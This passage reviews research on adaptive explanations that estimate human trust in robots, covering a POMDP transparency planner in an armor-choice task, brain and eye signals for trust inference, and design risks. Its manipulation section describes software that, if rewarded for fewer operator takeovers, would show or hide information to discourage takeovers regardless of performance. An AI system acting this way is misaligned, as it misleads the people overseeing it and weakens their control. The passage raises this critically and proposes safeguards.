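Software can choose among several levels of detail, not just whether to show a warning, and can account for the effort each level demands. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden.

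Participants searched 15 buildings per mission, some of which contained gunmen. Before each building, a robot that was right 70 percent of the time recommended light or heavy armor. A search took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, but participants in light armor lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The model has four parts.

| Part | In this task |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high), both hidden |
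| Actions | Low transparency (the recommendation and whether the robot detected gunmen), medium (plus a bar showing the danger level) or high (plus seven thermal images) |
| Observations | Whether the person agrees with the robot, and how quickly |
| Reward | Less time lost in the mission and less time spent deciding |

The formal model also counts the robot's recommendation and whether its last one was right as actions, because they affect the person, but the planner can choose only the level of transparency. The reward is:

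reward = −(*w* × mission time + (1 − *w*) × decision time)

The designer sets *w* between 0 and 1. A second lost in the mission counts the same as a second spent deciding when *w* is 0.5, and 19 times as much when *w* is 0.95.

Akash and colleagues estimated how people move between the states from 196 participants, who each completed one mission at each level of transparency. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust disagree more than 99 percent of the time. A single choice can therefore change the estimate drastically. If the software estimates an 87 percent chance that a person has high trust, the estimate rises above 99 percent when the person agrees and falls to about 12 percent when they disagree. "Trust" in this model means nearly the same thing as agreement, unlike in the Beta model, which was fitted to people's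 own ratings.

Suppose the robot recommends light armor, its last recommendation was right, and the participant has been agreeing with it slowly. The software estimates that both trust and workload are high. Light armor would take 3 seconds if the robot is right and 23 if it is wrong, or 9 on average, while heavy armor would take 7. A participant with no other information should therefore reject the recommendation, but one who trusts the robot probably won't. With low transparency, the participant has no way to judge the danger. The thermal images would help most but take longest to study. When *w* is 0.5, the software chooses medium transparency, because the danger bar helps the participant judge the recommendation and is the display most likely to reduce workload. When *w* is 0.95 and high trust is almost certain, it chooses the thermal images.

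If the robot recommends heavy armor, following the recommendation always takes 7 seconds, while rejecting it takes 17 seconds on average. In this case, the software always tries to raise trust.

The formula omits the main benefit of the images, which is helping participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A participant who sees a gunman in a thermal image will reject that recommendation and may accept the next one, but the formula assumes the same chance of agreement whether a particular recommendation is right or wrong. The planner uses only how often people agree with each type of recommendation.

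The researchers tested three versions of the planner, with different values of *w*, on two further groups of 100 and 97 people. The results fell between those of constant low and constant high transparency. People made the best decisions with the images always on screen and decided faster with less information. With *w* at 0.91, they made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The planner therefore lets a designer choose a compromise between decision quality and speed, but it did not improve on the best fixed display in both. A designer could also reach a compromise by showing the images for a random half of the buildings, but the experiments did not test this.

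### Signals from the brain and eyes

A person's choices reveal their trust only after they have acted. If software could detect a change in trust earlier, it could adjust the explanation before the person decides.

Eloy and colleagues looked for such a signal with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses infrared light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Nineteen teams, each with two students and a pre-programmed agent, placed crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The researchers compared brain activity in the 15 seconds before someone rejected one of the agent's placements by moving its marker with activity when people left a marker alone. An area near the front of the brain involved in judging others was more active before rejections, but only when the agent explained itself or was reliable. When the agent was unreliable, a different area was less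 active before rejections.

The researchers call prediction from these signals "feasible", but they compared averages and did not train a program to predict individual decisions. They cite an earlier experiment in which a program detected suspicion of another person with 76 percent accuracy.

Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, built separate models for each of ten students to predict trust from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The students wore caps with 62 electrodes while they watched a simulated robot arm place blocks with either 90 or 30 percent accuracy, and they moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Measures of how brain regions synchronized usually predicted the slider ratings better than signal strength in each region, though the improvement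 ranged from a few percent for some students to more than half for one.

The models did worst for students who moved the slider often and by large amounts, who may be the people whose trust most needs tracking. The researchers also tested each model on randomly chosen moments from the same session as its training data, so the results don't show that it would work the next day or with another robot. Neither this experiment nor the fNIRS one used the signals to change a display.

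Both teams also recorded eye movements, but one used them mainly to check the EEG data and the other left them for later analysis. Eye measures are less cumbersome than electrode caps but hard to interpret. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, note that people may look at something for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain.

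*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that combines brain, heart and eye signals to estimate a person's workload, stress and emotion, then uses those estimates to estimate trust. The system would adjust the timing, level of detail, content and format of its explanations to match. An overloaded firefighter would get a short summary, and a stressed one would get an early, calming explanation. The framework is conceptual, and whether these adjustments help still needs to be tested.

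One of their rules could do harm. When the AI performs badly, the system would try to recover trust by giving corrective or reassuring explanations and using confidence indicators to reinforce the impression of competence. Corrective explanations would help. But if the drones' routes have become worse, the coordinator should trust them less, and reassurance would encourage her to trust them more.

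### When the estimate is wrong

Any of these estimates can be wrong, and false alarms may outnumber real ones, as with the drones' motor warnings. If a sensor is right 76 percent of the time and the coordinator trusts the drones too much in 10 of 100 decisions, nearly three in four of its warnings will be false. Her heart rate may also rise because the ground crew is in danger, regardless of how much she trusts the drones.

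Designers can reduce these errors by waiting for repeated evidence, as Okamura and Yamada did, and can limit the harm by responding mildly. Showing her a two-second message she didn't need does little harm, but hiding the wind forecast because the software estimates that she is overloaded could do much more.

Neither remedy helps if the software's estimate of its own reliability is wrong. If a drone's camera has a fault that the software hasn't detected, and the coordinator starts checking pictures herself, the software will estimate that her trust is too low. It may then try to raise her trust when she is right to doubt it. A safer design would estimate reliability from results that somebody has checked independently.

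### When the display keeps changing

An adaptive display is also harder to learn. If the wind forecast appears beside some routes and not others, the coordinator may think the software ignored the wind for the others. Or she may notice that long explanations appear when she has been accepting many routes, and start treating a short explanation as a sign that the route is safe.

Akash and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their model, which they fitted to people who saw the same level of transparency for a whole mission. The planner sometimes changed the level rapidly from one building to the next, and the model leaves out any effect of the changes themselves. They suggest refitting it with data from changing displays, which would improve the predictions but wouldn't make the display easier to understand. Keeping the same display throughout and only adding to it, as in the pothole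 experiment, avoids most of the problem.

### When managing trust becomes manipulation

Software that can estimate trust and predict what will raise it can also raise it without good reason. In the armor task, the planner tried to raise trust only when following the robot would save the participant time, but the same mathematics would work with any reward. If a drone company rewarded the software for reducing how often operators take over, the software would learn to show them whatever discouraged them from taking over, whether or not the drone was flying well.

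Adjusting explanations to a person's trust can mislead them by leaving out information, even when everything shown is true. If the software shows the forecast when it supports the route and hides it when it doesn't, each screen is accurate, but the coordinator ends up trusting the software too much. The planner therefore can't be defended just by pointing out that it showed people only what the robot had actually detected, or that every display influences trust, including one that never changes.

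Some methods of raising trust give people no information about a system's reliability. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could help rebuild trust by staying close to people and moving in step with them. A drone that hovers beside the ground crew may come to feel like part of the team, even though hovering there does not improve its routes.

Designers can guard against manipulation by letting the coordinator open the full explanation at any time and by telling her when and why the display has changed. Lyons's idea that a machine should show what it has inferred about the person would cover this. Designers should also reward the software when she accepts good routes and rejects bad ones, rather than whenever she agrees with it, so that persuading her to accept a bad route earns no reward. This is harder during a search, because nobody yet knows which routes are bad.

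### Aiming for sufficient trust

Much research on robots concerns how to repair trust after a failure, and the results are mixed. A review cited by Webb and Hunt found that apologies worked better soon after a failure, but the fire-alarm experiments found that they worked better later. Webb and Hunt argue that teams should instead aim throughout a mission for trust that is good enough for the next task.

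The trust a task requires can change even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the coordinator expects 80 percent of the drones' routes to be good. That may be enough over an open field, but not above a cliff with the ground crew below. A system that responds only to failures would do nothing here. Webb and Hunt offer three responses: raising her trust, lowering it if the drones are poorly suited to the task, or reducing the trust she needs by giving her more control. For example, if she approves each turn above the cliff, she can use a drone she wouldn't let fly there alone.

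Reducing the trust she needs avoids much of the manipulation problem, because it changes what the drone may do instead of trying to change her opinion. It also works when her doubts are justified. If only 80 percent of routes are good and the cliff requires 95 percent, persuading her to expect 95 percent would make her overtrust the drones. Aiming for sufficient trust is therefore safe only if the system also checks that her trust doesn't exceed the drones' reliability.

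Webb and Hunt have outlined their proposal but not tested it as a whole. They cite their own experiment, in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots and in some cases lost communication with them. One participant said of the lost communication, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt hope that such movements could give early warning of falling trust, but a correlation in 22 people doesn't show that the warning would come in time or be right often enough to act on.

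Giving people more control also takes more of their time. The coordinator can approve every turn of one drone above a cliff, but not of six at once. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before a mission on when control will shift, and she could use that discussion to decide how many drones may require her attention at once.
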